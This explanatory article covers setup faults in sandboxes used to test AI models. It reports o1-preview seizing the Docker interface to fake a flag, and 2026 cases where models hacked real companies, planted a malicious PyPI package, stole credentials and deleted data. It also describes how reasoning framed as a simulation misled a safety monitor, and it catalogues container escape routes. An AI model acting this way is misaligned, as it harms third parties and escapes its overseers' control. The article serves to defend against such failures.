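# Common operational failures in sandboxes that host AI tests

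## What a test sandbox is and the ordinary ways it fails

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which an AI model can run code without reaching real systems. AI companies and government institutes use sandboxes to find out what a model can do before they release or approve it, including whether it can break into computers. The isolation depends on many settings, accounts, updates and background services, all of which people have to set up and maintain. The subject drew wide attention in 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each reported that models under test had acted against real organisations. Setup or maintenance faults contributed in every case, though to very different degrees.

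### Why models run in sandboxes

A language model on its own only produces text. To test whether it can write software or attack a network, testers give it tools, such as a command line, and a program runs the commands the model writes. A model that works this way over many steps, with little supervision, is called an agent.

Software developers have long run untrusted programs in sandboxes. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, an August 2025 post introducing the institute's own sandbox software, explains that agents make this harder because the instructions come straight from the agent under test, and testers can't easily predict which tools it will need, how well it will use them or whether it will pursue goals that nobody gave it. But a sandbox that permits too little spoils the test. AISI found that some existing products ran Python code securely but cut the agent off from files or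 the internet, which ruled out many of the tasks AISI wanted to set.

Tests of hacking ability make this tension worse. Many are capture-the-flag tests, security exercises in which the model must break into a simulated target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Larger exercises use a cyber range, a simulated network built for attack and defence. Laboratories often get these exercises from an evaluation partner, an outside organisation that builds or runs tests for them, so two organisations share responsibility for one environment.

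Developers also tend to switch off some of the public product's safeguards in such tests. A released model usually comes with classifiers, separate programs that recognise and block dangerous activity. If they stayed on, the test would partly measure the classifiers instead of the model. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the events of July 2026 that it ran ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, without the production classifiers in order to estimate the model's maximum ability. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the same reason and adds that the practice is safe only if the test is properly contained.

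Switching off the classifiers does not remove the model's own training. The Claude models in Anthropic's incidents still had their safety training, and a well-behaved model might decline to do harm even in a badly built sandbox. But testers can hardly rely on that, because they don't yet know how the model will behave. Containment therefore has to come mostly from the environment. In an engineering post, Anthropic distinguishes containment, which means limiting what an agent can do, from supervision, which means watching what it does.

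### The parts of a typical setup

Inspect is a good worked example because AISI, which released it as an open-source testing framework in May 2024, is not the only tester that uses it. The Sandboxing Toolkit is a set of additions to Inspect. AISI has helped three other organizations adopt the toolkit: its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the independent testing groups METR and Apollo Research.

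The model usually runs on its developer's servers, and testers reach it through an interface that accepts and returns text. Inspect sends the task to that interface. When the model replies with a command, Inspect runs it in the sandbox and sends the output back to the model, which then writes its next command. Inspect stays outside the sandbox, so the sandbox needs no connection to the model, and testers can cut off the sandbox's network access completely.

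According to AISI's *Sandboxing*, part of the Inspect documentation, only the work that a tool explicitly sends to the sandbox runs inside it, while the tool's own code runs in the main Inspect process. A web-search tool can therefore reach the internet even when the sandbox has no network access.

The sandbox is normally a container or a virtual machine, and the machine it runs on is called the host. A container is a packaged environment that shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls access to memory, files and hardware. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Docker's *Isolation layers* makes the same distinction. A flaw in the host's kernel threatens every container on the host, while a model inside a virtual machine has another barrier to cross. AISI's toolkit therefore offers virtual machines for high-risk tests and containers for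 the rest. Testers can also run containers inside a virtual machine.

The network boundary around the sandbox is the set of rules that determine which connections may pass. The most important part here is outbound access, the sandbox's ability to open connections to outside systems, including the internet. The strictest common rule is default deny, which blocks every connection except those on an approved list. OpenAI controlled the network boundary separately from the container, and the rules varied by workload. Some tests had no internet access, while others needed a browser or software packages.

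Most setups also have shared services, because agents need software packages. Programmers usually install ready-made packages from public registries rather than write everything themselves, and an agent doing realistic work has to do the same. A package proxy is an internal server that fetches and stores packages so that sandboxes don't have to contact the internet directly. OpenAI used a commercial product, Artifactory, for this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Artifactory had its own internet access for the limited purpose of fetching packages. A machine that sandboxes can reach, and that can itself reach the internet, is part of the sandbox boundary even if nobody designed it to be.

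AISI advises testers to make three decisions about isolation: which tools the model gets, how strongly the sandbox separates it from the host, and what it can reach over the network. Strong isolation in one area does not make up for weak isolation in another. For example, a virtual machine with an open internet connection protects the host but leaves other systems on the internet exposed to the model.

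### Five kinds of ordinary fault

The faults in this table are familiar from any company's computer department. The examples are invented.

| Fault | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Misconfiguration | A setting differs from what the operators intended or believed | A tester reuses an old settings file that turns internet access back on |
| Missing patch | The operators have not installed an available fix for a published flaw | The host is two months behind on kernel updates |
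| Excess privilege | A user, program or service has rights that its task does not need | A container that only runs short scripts has administrator rights over the host |
| Exposed credential | A password, key or token lies where someone with no right to it can read it | An engineer leaves a cloud key in a folder that every sandbox can open |
| Neglected service | A service keeps running although nobody maintains or watches it | A file server from a finished project still accepts connections from test machines |

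A sandbox can be misconfigured even when the software's default is safe. If a tester supplies no settings for a Docker sandbox, Inspect generates a settings file that disables network access. But if the tester writes a file, perhaps only to give the container more memory, it replaces the generated one entirely, including the line that disabled the network. Docker's own default then applies, which allows outbound internet access. The documentation warns about this, but a tester who misses the warning may still believe the sandbox has no internet access.

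Inspect checks that the installed version of Docker is recent enough to have the features Inspect needs, but it does not check for security updates. Its documentation makes the operator responsible for security updates to both Docker and the host's operating system. A machine can pass the check and still have a known vulnerability, which is a software flaw that is already public, usually with a number in the international CVE catalogue and often with a patch. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maker when someone first exploits it, so no patch exists yet.

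Patching a sandbox removes the easy escape routes, but a capable model can still find harder ones. In March 2026, AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reported that every successful breakout in its new benchmark used a flaw that was already public. This is limited evidence that patching works, because AISI had built the public scenarios around known types of weakness. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) gives better evidence from an August trial, in which a researcher at the security firm asked the model GPT 5.6-Cyber to get out of a virtual machine on an ordinary Linux computer. The model first escaped through recently published flaws in the host's kernel. After a full update, it escaped through published flaws whose fixes had not reached the standard packages or that nobody had classed as security problems. It looked for zero-days, and found them, only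 after the researcher rebuilt the virtual-machine software from the latest source.

Excess privilege, unlike misconfiguration, may be deliberate. It violates the principle of least privilege, which is to give each user, program or service only the rights its task needs. By default, Inspect blocks Docker sandboxes from writing to folders on the host, since a model could use that access to change the settings for later tests. But testers can turn the block off, and it covers only shared folders. According to the documentation, privileged containers (containers with unusually broad rights over the host) can still provide a way to reach the host, as can access to the Docker socket, which programs use to send commands to Docker. AISI's benchmark included both, and the more advanced models frequently escaped through them when told to try.

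A credential proves identity to a system and carries rights, so anyone who copies one gets those rights too. Sharing credentials makes this worse. OpenAI gave many of its test workloads the same login to the package proxy, which was convenient but left little to distinguish one user from another. Neglected services cause trouble because nobody is looking at them. An old function may stay switched on for years because removing it might break something. In June 2026, agents at OpenAI obtained administrator rights through a legacy function of the package proxy.

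A single mistake can belong to two of these kinds of failure, but the labels are still useful because each identifies a different task that somebody did not do.

### How two small faults make a way out

Suppose a small laboratory tests coding agents in containers. The containers can connect only to a package proxy on the internal network, and the proxy fetches packages from the internet. This example and its two faults are invented.

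The proxy's administrator account still has the default password printed in the maker's public manual. An engineer notices but puts off changing it, reasoning that no outsider can reach the proxy. The firewall also lets the proxy connect to any address on the internet, although the proxy needs to reach only two package registries. A colleague notices this but puts off fixing it too, reasoning that the proxy only fetches packages and that only an administrator could make it do anything else.

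Each engineer would be right about their own fault if the other fault did not exist. Together, the faults give a model in a container a route to the whole internet, because it can log in to the proxy as administrator and change where the proxy connects. The container and its network rule still work as intended. Fixing either fault would have closed the route, since a new password would have kept the model from changing the proxy, and a tighter firewall would have limited even an altered proxy to the two registries.

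Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) describes a similar case outside the laboratory. Anthony Pillitiere, a co-founder of the security company Horizon3, ran a prototype hacking agent on his home network. The agent found the administration page of a sound card, a device few people would have considered part of the agent's containment. It looked up the default login on the web and used it. A misconfigured firewall then let the agent move beyond his network and start scanning other systems.

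### Open paths, exploited flaws and granted access

The word "escape" can refer to three different events in which a model under test reaches somebody else's computer. *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*, ComplexDiscovery's review of disclosures from July and August 2026, warns against reading the incidents as one recurring escape.

A model may use a path that was left open by mistake. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, the models were told they had no internet access, and Anthropic and its evaluation partner believed this too, but the machines were online. The models broke into real companies' systems without having to break out of the sandbox first.

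A model may instead exploit a flaw to get past a barrier, which can fairly be called an escape. In July 2026, OpenAI's models had no direct internet access but got out through a previously unknown vulnerability in the package proxy.

A model may also misuse access that its testers deliberately gave it. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took unsanctioned and potentially harmful action against real people and organisations, using an internet connection that the institute had enabled so the agents could download tools. The report says that no model left its sandbox. The most serious attempts failed, and the institute's investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

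Asking what the operators believed about the path, and whether the model had to defeat a control to use it, helps tell these events apart. Some cases are still hard to classify. ComplexDiscovery describes a test in which Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, copied the answers from the code-sharing site GitHub. The testers had deliberately allowed access to GitHub for package maintenance, but their approved list was broader than that purpose required. A long incident can also contain more than one kind of event. Before OpenAI's agents exploited the proxy in July, other agents had used their existing login to leave each other messages on it, without exploiting a flaw.

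The distinction describes how containment failed but does not settle how well the model behaved. In July Anthropic judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend. Anthropic revised that view in a later assessment, which added a fourth incident. It still held that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, but it also found that the models had been reckless and had leaned towards treating the real internet as a simulation in their reasoning, despite considerable evidence against it.

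## Excess privilege on a test host: OpenAI's o1 test in 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI was preparing to release o1-preview, the first of a family of models trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI tested the model on capture-the-flag challenges, and in one attempt it got the flag by taking control of Docker, the software that ran the test containers. OpenAI (2024) described the episode in the system card, the safety report it published with the new models.

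### What happened in the test

The model was a version of o1-preview without the extra safety training that the released version received. OpenAI gave it a Linux system with security tools and allowed it up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt. The challenge was to break into software in a separate container on the test network and retrieve the flag.

A bug in OpenAI's test system kept the target container from starting. When the model couldn't connect, it treated the problem as a possible fault in looking up the target's address and scanned the network. A misconfigured container network had left Docker's management interface reachable on the virtual machine that hosted the containers, and the model found it. The model used the interface to find the broken target and briefly tried to work out why it had not started. When that failed, it started an altered copy of the target and got the flag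 from the copy.

The bug made the task impossible to complete as intended, and the unrelated network misconfiguration left another way to finish it. A network rule blocking test containers from the host's management services would have removed that option, and a check that the target was running would have ended the attempt before the model looked for another way. The system card does not specify which setting was wrong or whether the interface was supposed to require authentication. It mentions no login that the model had to get past.

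OpenAI called the behaviour "benign" and within the range of administration and troubleshooting work that it expects models to do. But it also said the episode reflected key elements of power seeking and instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same useful things, such as resources and access. The model could not reach its goal at first, so it gained control of the host and used that control to reach it.

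OpenAI wrote that its test infrastructure "remained secure as it was designed to", because its security did not depend on the container or the virtual machine. Assuming that the inner barriers will fail is good design. But the card doesn't identify the barrier OpenAI relied on, so an outsider can't judge how much protection was left. Nothing in the card suggests that the model reached anything beyond the test.

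The fault could still have made the test result wrong. The model produced a correct flag without solving the challenge, so a scoring program that checked only the flag would have recorded a successful hack.

### Why Docker's interface gives control of the host

The interface belongs to the Docker daemon, a background program that creates, starts and stops containers. The daemon normally runs as root, the Linux administrator account with unrestricted rights, and uses those rights to carry out requests. Docker explains in its security documentation that whoever controls the daemon can share any part of the host's disk with a container, or all of it, without limiting what the container does there. Someone with no account on the host can therefore change any file on it if the daemon accepts their requests.

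Docker advises letting only trusted users control the daemon. Tenable's *2.7 Ensure TLS authentication for Docker daemon is configured*, an entry from a widely used checklist of Docker settings, warns that anyone who can reach the daemon over a network port could gain full access to the host. By default, the daemon gives full access even to a program that only needs to list the running containers. The o1 episode therefore involved excess privilege as well as misconfiguration, because the network setting let the sandbox connect to the daemon and the connection gave it full access.

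By default, only programs on the host can reach the interface, so operators have to choose to put it on a network. They often do so because one program can then manage containers on many machines, which helps a team that runs hundreds of tests at once. Some operators use a firewall to keep other machines out, but Docker warns that containers on the same host may still be able to reach the interface. In an ordinary company the main worry is an outside intruder, but in a model test the untrusted program is already in one of the containers.

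The safest setting is the default, which gives no network access to the daemon. If a team needs remote control, Docker recommends an encrypted connection that authenticates both sides, using either SSH or TLS certificates. In March 2024, six months before OpenAI published its card, Docker contributor David Karlsson (2024) added a notice that Docker would retire unprotected remote connections. According to Docker's list of retired features, from version 27 the daemon refuses to start if an operator switches off TLS checks while allowing remote connections. The card does not give the Docker version or settings OpenAI used, so it is unclear whether this change would have caught its mistake.

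Certificates only restrict who can connect to the Docker daemon. Anyone with a valid one still controls the host, so leaving a certificate inside a sandbox would recreate the problem. Docker also has a rootless mode, which runs the daemon without administrator rights and limits the damage if someone takes it over.

### Other rights that containers often get and rarely need

Access to the daemon is an extreme case, but several other common settings also give a container more power over its host than it needs. AISI notes that such mistakes easily arise in developer tools, improvised test systems and fast-changing prototypes. Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone (2017) point out in *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security*, a bulletin from the US standards institute, that containers make developers, instead of the operations team, largely responsible for the security of the software in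 them. This partly explains the mistakes, because in an AI laboratory the person who decides what the container can do may well be a researcher who needs a test working by the evening.

*Pod Security Standards* defines three policies that are useful for assessing these settings. It is part of the guidance for Kubernetes, software that runs containers across a group of machines called a cluster. The Privileged policy has no restrictions. Baseline blocks known ways for a container to gain extra rights and is easy to adopt. Restricted follows current best practice but sacrifices some compatibility.

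**Privileged containers.** A privileged container can do almost everything that the host can do, because the setting turns off most of the mechanisms that separate the two. Even the Baseline policy forbids it. The setting exists for special jobs such as running Docker inside a container, which a realistic programming test may require. It also quickly fixes a "permission denied" error, because it grants the missing permission along with all the others.

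The narrower alternative is to grant only the missing right. Linux divides root's powers into separate "capabilities", such as the right to change network settings, and Docker recommends removing every capability that a program does not explicitly need. Working out which ones it needs takes time, and Kubernetes offers no standard policy between Privileged and Baseline because needs in that range vary so much between applications. A hurried team may therefore find the unrestricted option easier. If a test needs broad rights, its container can run in its own disposable virtual machine. According to the Kubernetes guidance, restricting rights matters less when a workload is isolated from the host's kernel.

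**Writable host folders.** Teams share folders between host and container to deliver task files and collect results. A container's files normally disappear with it, and Chandramouli and colleagues recommend storing lasting data elsewhere. The danger depends on which folders a program can write to. It can change how the host behaves by writing to the host's system folders, or falsify results by writing to a folder of scores. Sharing an entire project folder takes one line of configuration, and nobody has to work out which files the test uses, but it may expose far more than the task files.

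The NIST bulletin says that containers should not be able to attach sensitive system folders, and the Baseline policy bans direct sharing of host folders. A temporary folder or a separate storage volume usually works instead. Testers can make the input files read-only and copy the results out when the run ends.

**Running as root.** Many ready-made containers start as root, and installing software usually requires it. Testers may also want the model to have root inside its container, as AISI's researchers did for most tasks in their escape benchmark. Docker reduces the danger by removing many of root's usual powers by default, but root is still a risk when another barrier fails. Docker warns that its default rights and shared folders may not fully isolate a container, especially if the kernel has a vulnerability. An unpatched kernel was part of OpenAI's trouble in July 2026.

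A test that doesn't need administrator rights can run under an ordinary account, with its software installed beforehand. For tests that do need them, Docker can map root inside the container to an ordinary account on the host. The model can then install packages in its container, but if it escapes, it doesn't start with administrator rights on the host. Docker leaves this feature off by default. Kubernetes's Restricted policy requires containers to run as an ordinary user, but its Baseline policy doesn't, so a team can adopt Baseline and still run everything as root.

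**Broad service accounts.** A service account is an identity for a program instead of a person. In Kubernetes, it lets software in a container send requests to the interface that manages the cluster. By default, Kubernetes places a credential for the account inside the container, even if the software never uses it. The default account can do very little, but if a team has given it administrator rights, a model that reads the credential has much the same power that o1-preview found in 2024, over a whole cluster instead of one host.

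One powerful account is convenient because it works for every test and never fails for lack of permission. OpenAI's package proxy had a shared login in 2026 for a similar reason. It is safer to give each test its own account, limited to the part of the cluster that the test uses, and to put no credentials in a container that doesn't need to manage anything.

### A capable model or a careless setup

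Popular accounts of the o1 episode tended to credit the model. ZME Science wrote that most models would have stopped when the target failed. Some evidence supports crediting the model. Nobody had told it about the interface, and after its connection failed, it scanned the network, attempted a repair and finally used a workaround. OpenAI reported that o1-preview and its smaller sibling o1-mini were better than the older GPT-4o at revising a failed plan. It also found that their reasoning skills led to more reward hacking, which means reaching the measured goal in an easier way than the testers intended. Most of the two models' solutions to the capture-the-flag challenges were shortcuts that the contest organisers had not foreseen.

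But o1-preview had limited hacking ability. With twelve attempts at each challenge, the final version solved 43% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 7.3% at professional level. OpenAI says that this version performed about as well as the one without the extra safety training. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), published that December for the finished o1 model, used a revised method and reported higher scores for o1-preview, at 25% for college level and 16% for professional level. OpenAI still rated the model's cybersecurity risk as low. In this episode, the model exploited no software flaw, since the interface worked as Docker had designed it. The testers had also supplied the scanning tools and asked the model to break into something on that network.

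For anyone who runs a sandbox, the setup matters more than the model's ability. Closing the interface would have stopped o1-preview, or a far better model, from using it. The model's ability affects how long such a mistake is likely to go unused, and that time has shrunk. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models told to escape in AISI's benchmark reliably exploited common container misconfigurations, and that many of the attempts cost only around a dollar. An update added that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which came out within two months of the paper, had saturated the public version of the benchmark, scoring too high for it to measure further progress. Operators can no longer reasonably hope, as they might have in 2024, that a model will overlook an open management interface.

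It may still be too harsh to call OpenAI's mistake careless, since security specialists left similar gaps while building a test of sandbox escape. During the development of Marchand and colleagues' benchmark, models found four ways out that the team had not intended, two of them through default login credentials in the virtual machine around the container. The team now reads the records of successful runs to see whether the model took the intended route. This check would also expose a flag obtained the way o1-preview obtained it.

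The system card describes only one attempt. It doesn't report how many other attempts gave o1-preview access to the open interface without the model using it, or whether OpenAI tried a different model in the same broken environment, so outsiders can't tell how unusual o1-preview's behaviour was. OpenAI reported in the December card that it had not seen this reward hacking from the finished o1 on its cybersecurity tasks. The newer model may have behaved better, or OpenAI may have repaired the target and the network.

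## Test environments left open to the internet: Irregular, January to July 2026

In OpenAI's 2024 test, a misconfigured network let a model take control of the machine that hosted the test. In 2026, a similar mistake at Irregular, which builds and runs hacking tests for several AI laboratories, gave models access to the internet. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google used that access to break into real organisations' systems. Irregular had 50 employees, its co-founder Omer Nevo said in Globes' *Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm* (2026).

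### What each side believed about the network

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises against fictional companies. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Irregular's machines could connect to the internet. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and said that neither company had known about the misconfiguration before late July.

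A sentence in a prompt can't block a connection, and this one also gave the model a reason to treat any real system it reached as part of the exercise. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, points out that the instructions for one exercise gave the internal addresses where the model should find its target. But Anthropic says no prompt limited where Claude could look for the flag.

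It is less clear what Irregular thought the two sides had agreed. In its August account, Irregular called the internet access unintentional, but also argued that controlled access is sometimes necessary because real attackers use the internet and a test without it is less realistic. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, cites a source who said that these evaluations typically had internet access and that the laboratories and Irregular were not fully aligned on procedures and safeguards.

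Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, gave a plainer explanation at a Bloomberg conference in London on 3 November. He said that nobody had configured the isolation controls for these tests and that Irregular fixed the problem the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's report. He also cited time pressure.

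Lahav's account fits the other evidence. If these tests usually had internet access, forgetting to block it may have been enough to leave a machine open. Under default deny, a forgotten step instead leaves the test without a connection it needs, and somebody notices because the test doesn't work.

The earliest known break-in from Irregular's environments dates from January 2026 and the latest from early July. Time pressure explains a single missed setting better than a fault that lasted half a year. Lahav's reported remarks don't explain why no check caught the problem during that time.

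### What Anthropic's models did

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. Four of the six runs were of the same exercise against the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents. In September it added a fourth incident, from January, bringing the total to seven runs. Anthropic says each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

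In the exercise with four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. Irregular's engineers had chosen a company name that, unknown to them, matched a real domain. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model used about 1,800 of its roughly 2,070 actions to attack the intended target but didn't find the user's name there. It then searched for anything else belonging to the company and found a real business with a nearly identical name, whose web application was online. The model downloaded user records, deleted a user's account and collected chat histories before it lost access.

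Across the four runs, the model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic considered this the most serious impact of the incidents it disclosed in July. In every run the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two runs it argued that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 found credentials inside its exercise and used them to reach the internet. The exercise also contained instructions for a fictional company's new developers to install a package from PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package did not exist, so the model published a malicious one under that name and waited for the fictional company to install it. Getting a PyPI account took most of the session. The model tried many email providers, looked for a phone number to register with and briefly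 tried to find money to pay for one.

PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed and run it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in sandboxes to check them for malware. One company's scanner exposed its own credentials to this untrusted code, a common sandbox failure, and the model used them to get into that company's live database.

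The third incident involved an unreleased research model. It worked on its assigned target as intended until the test environment shut the target down, as configured, after 24 hours. The model could reach the internet by routing traffic through the machines it had been asked to attack. It tested whether this internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a sealed replica, and scanned roughly 9,000 targets. It then broke into one company's application through well-known weaknesses, including credentials on an exposed debug page. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real and unrelated to the exercise.

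In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its target by giving it a network address that another machine was using. The model identified the task as now impossible and tried to end it, but the command failed because Anthropic's test software was misconfigured. It tried seven more times. It also found the route to the internet that the research model later used, entered a third party's machine and gained administrator rights with a password it found in a file. It read one person's personal information and collected more credentials before it used up its allowance of text.

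The open network gave models a path to the internet, and the target that shut down and the broken stop command made a model more likely to use it. As in o1-preview's test two years earlier, a model that could not complete its task as intended started looking elsewhere. Checking that each exercise was still solvable and providing a working way to give up would have reduced the danger even with the network open.

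### The same environment at OpenAI, Meta and Google

Irregular told OpenAI about a similar case on 29 July, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed it on 4 August. A fictional target's name had again matched a real domain. OpenAI's model exploited what appeared to be a basic flaw in the real website, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. OpenAI stressed that the model had not broken out of a sandbox or used a zero-day. Irregular had found no impact beyond the site's own data but had not finished its audit.

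Meta's case became public the next day. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, reported that the model Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. Willison (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quoted a Meta spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". EconoTimes reported that the test took place in early July, that the model changed a website's database, and that Meta's security team reviewed more than 10,000 records of the model's activity.

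Meta blamed the contractor, but in a letter of 7 August the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's own sandboxing, its ability to detect unusual activity as it happened, and how it decided to authorise tests with reduced safeguards.

Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Sabin reports that the fictional target again shared its name with a real company. The model got into one system by guessing passwords and into the other two with credentials it found in a public repository. It stopped after identifying the companies as real. An Irregular spokesperson said that the same security issues had caused the other laboratories' incidents, and that Irregular had notified the laboratories involved in late July.

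The public learned of the problem in stages over seven weeks. Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the separate announcements made what was largely one supplier's problem look like a string of unrelated breakouts. Before Google's announcement, ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'* had noted that Irregular listed Google as a customer, which hinted that Google might be affected.

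### Why nobody noticed until July

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, which prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests that day after finding suspicious transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. It had identified three incidents by the next day, and it notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it reached that day had not noticed the intrusions.

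Irregular gives several reasons for missing them. Before a release, it typically runs thousands of simulations or more on several models and usually has 48 to 72 hours to deliver the results. That leaves little time to read the logs. If a run takes 34 hours and the results are due in 48, 14 hours remain for everything else.

The logs are also hard to read. The models are supposed to be attacking something, so ordinary monitoring software flags almost everything they do. According to Irregular, the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run.

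The one attack that hits a real company is hard to pick out, but an internet connection is easier to detect. If a test is supposed to have no internet access, any successful connection to a public address is a sign of trouble, whatever the model does with it. According to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*, experts told CNBC that monitoring could have detected the connection in time to stop the experiment. An even simpler check would have been to try connecting to an outside address before the first run. Anthropic acknowledged that checking all internet paths beforehand and watching the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

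Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had monitored some high-risk tests live, but in general had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. A random tenth of the 141,006 transcripts would have had about a 47% chance of including at least one of the six bad runs, and a random hundredth about a 6% chance. Anthropic did not give the size of its samples.

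Even a reviewer who picked the right transcript might have missed the problem. When Anthropic later applied one of its automated monitors to the Mythos 5 run, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the activity as allowed. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

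In the July review, Anthropic used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts so that it could disclose the incidents quickly, but the agent missed a set from test runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the missed transcripts in August, while gathering records for the testing group METR, and found the January incident among them. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The wider search found no other incident of similar severity.

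### How rare the break-ins were

Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. If each run independently had a chance p = 6/141,006 of ending in a break-in, the chance of at least one break-in in n runs would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, because (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all n runs pass without one.

| Number of runs | Chance of at least one break-in, counting six runs | The same, counting three incidents |
|---|---|---|
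| 1,000 | 4% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 35% | 19% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 88% |

On these assumptions, a team that runs a thousand tests will probably see no break-ins, while a laboratory that runs a hundred thousand should expect about four. A long period without a break-in is therefore weak evidence that a sandbox is closed.

The percentages are only illustrative, because neither assumption holds. The 141,006 runs came from a mix of environments, and the risk would have been almost zero in a properly sealed one and must have been higher than average in an open one. The runs were also not independent, since four of the six shared one scenario, with the same name and the same real company online. The right-hand column roughly corrects for this by counting those four as one event.

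The January run can't simply be added to the six, because it came from transcripts that the first scan missed, and Anthropic has not said how many it missed. The risk also depends on the model and on how often an exercise leaves it without a solvable task. Irregular's figure of fewer than 1 in 10,000 is compatible with Anthropic's, but it covers only "advanced simulations", and Irregular gives no count.

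The break-in rate is also the wrong measure for finding the fault. Break-ins were rare because most models stayed with their assigned targets, not because most machines were closed off from the internet. Any run in an affected environment could have used the open connection. A tester could have found it in a minute by checking once, while a break-in might take tens of thousands of runs to appear.

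### Whether the models were also at fault

Anthropic's view of the incidents changed twice in six weeks. In July, it considered them closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. It thought the models had arguably been reasonable to mistake real systems for simulated ones, since they had been told in the prompt that there was no internet. It was also somewhat encouraged that its newest model had stopped on its own.

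By 31 August, Anthropic was describing a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. The first was motivated reasoning, in which the models may have interpreted the evidence in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The second was a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic still thought its false statement about internet access had contributed, and it had not yet determined whether the models had knowingly ignored signs that their targets were real.

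The September assessment withdrew part of the July argument. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said about them. It had since tested those statements, partly by cutting off a transcript at a chosen point, changing some of the text and letting the model continue.

The results for Mythos 5 were the most worrying. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation, and the copies classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly stated this for roughly 1% of them. Adding stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention the possibility, but no less likely to continue. It abandoned its original way of publishing the package only after an unambiguous statement that it was dealing with a live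 machine on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of continuations.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified its target as a real company but treated attacking it as permitted. In replays of the original situation, it went on to interact with the company's system about 69% of the time. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A banner on the system forbidding access cut the rate to about 23%, and most of those interactions were harmless reading. A note from the operator forbidding access cut the rate to zero.

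The research model's decision to stop was also less reassuring than it had seemed in July. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. Anthropic is unsure whether the model would eventually have stopped in the others.

The same experiments suggest that a better setup could have prevented much of the harm. The research model had no approved way to abandon its task. When Anthropic gave it one, it gave up every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the model's next action, but in only 40% when three turns separated the two. Clear instructions therefore help, but they can't replace blocking the connection over a run of a thousand actions.

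Anthropic also recreated the situation on a realistic simulated internet and ran several models through it. Each had to solve a capture-the-flag task whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Anthropic counted how often a model did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so 82% of the time. The rate was 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. It was 22% for Opus 4.7 and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5, the lowest.

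Models given the same faulty task behaved very differently, which suggests that the setup was not the whole explanation. But every model misbehaved at least some of the time, so choosing a better-behaved one would not have made the open network safe. Anthropic tentatively suggested in July that more advanced models respond more appropriately, but the results undermine this, since Mythos 5 did far worse than the older Opus 4.7.

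Anthropic believes that a training decision probably contributed to Mythos 5's behaviour. During the model's final training, the company left out some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, because there was weak evidence that they made the model lazy. It now calls this a mistake.

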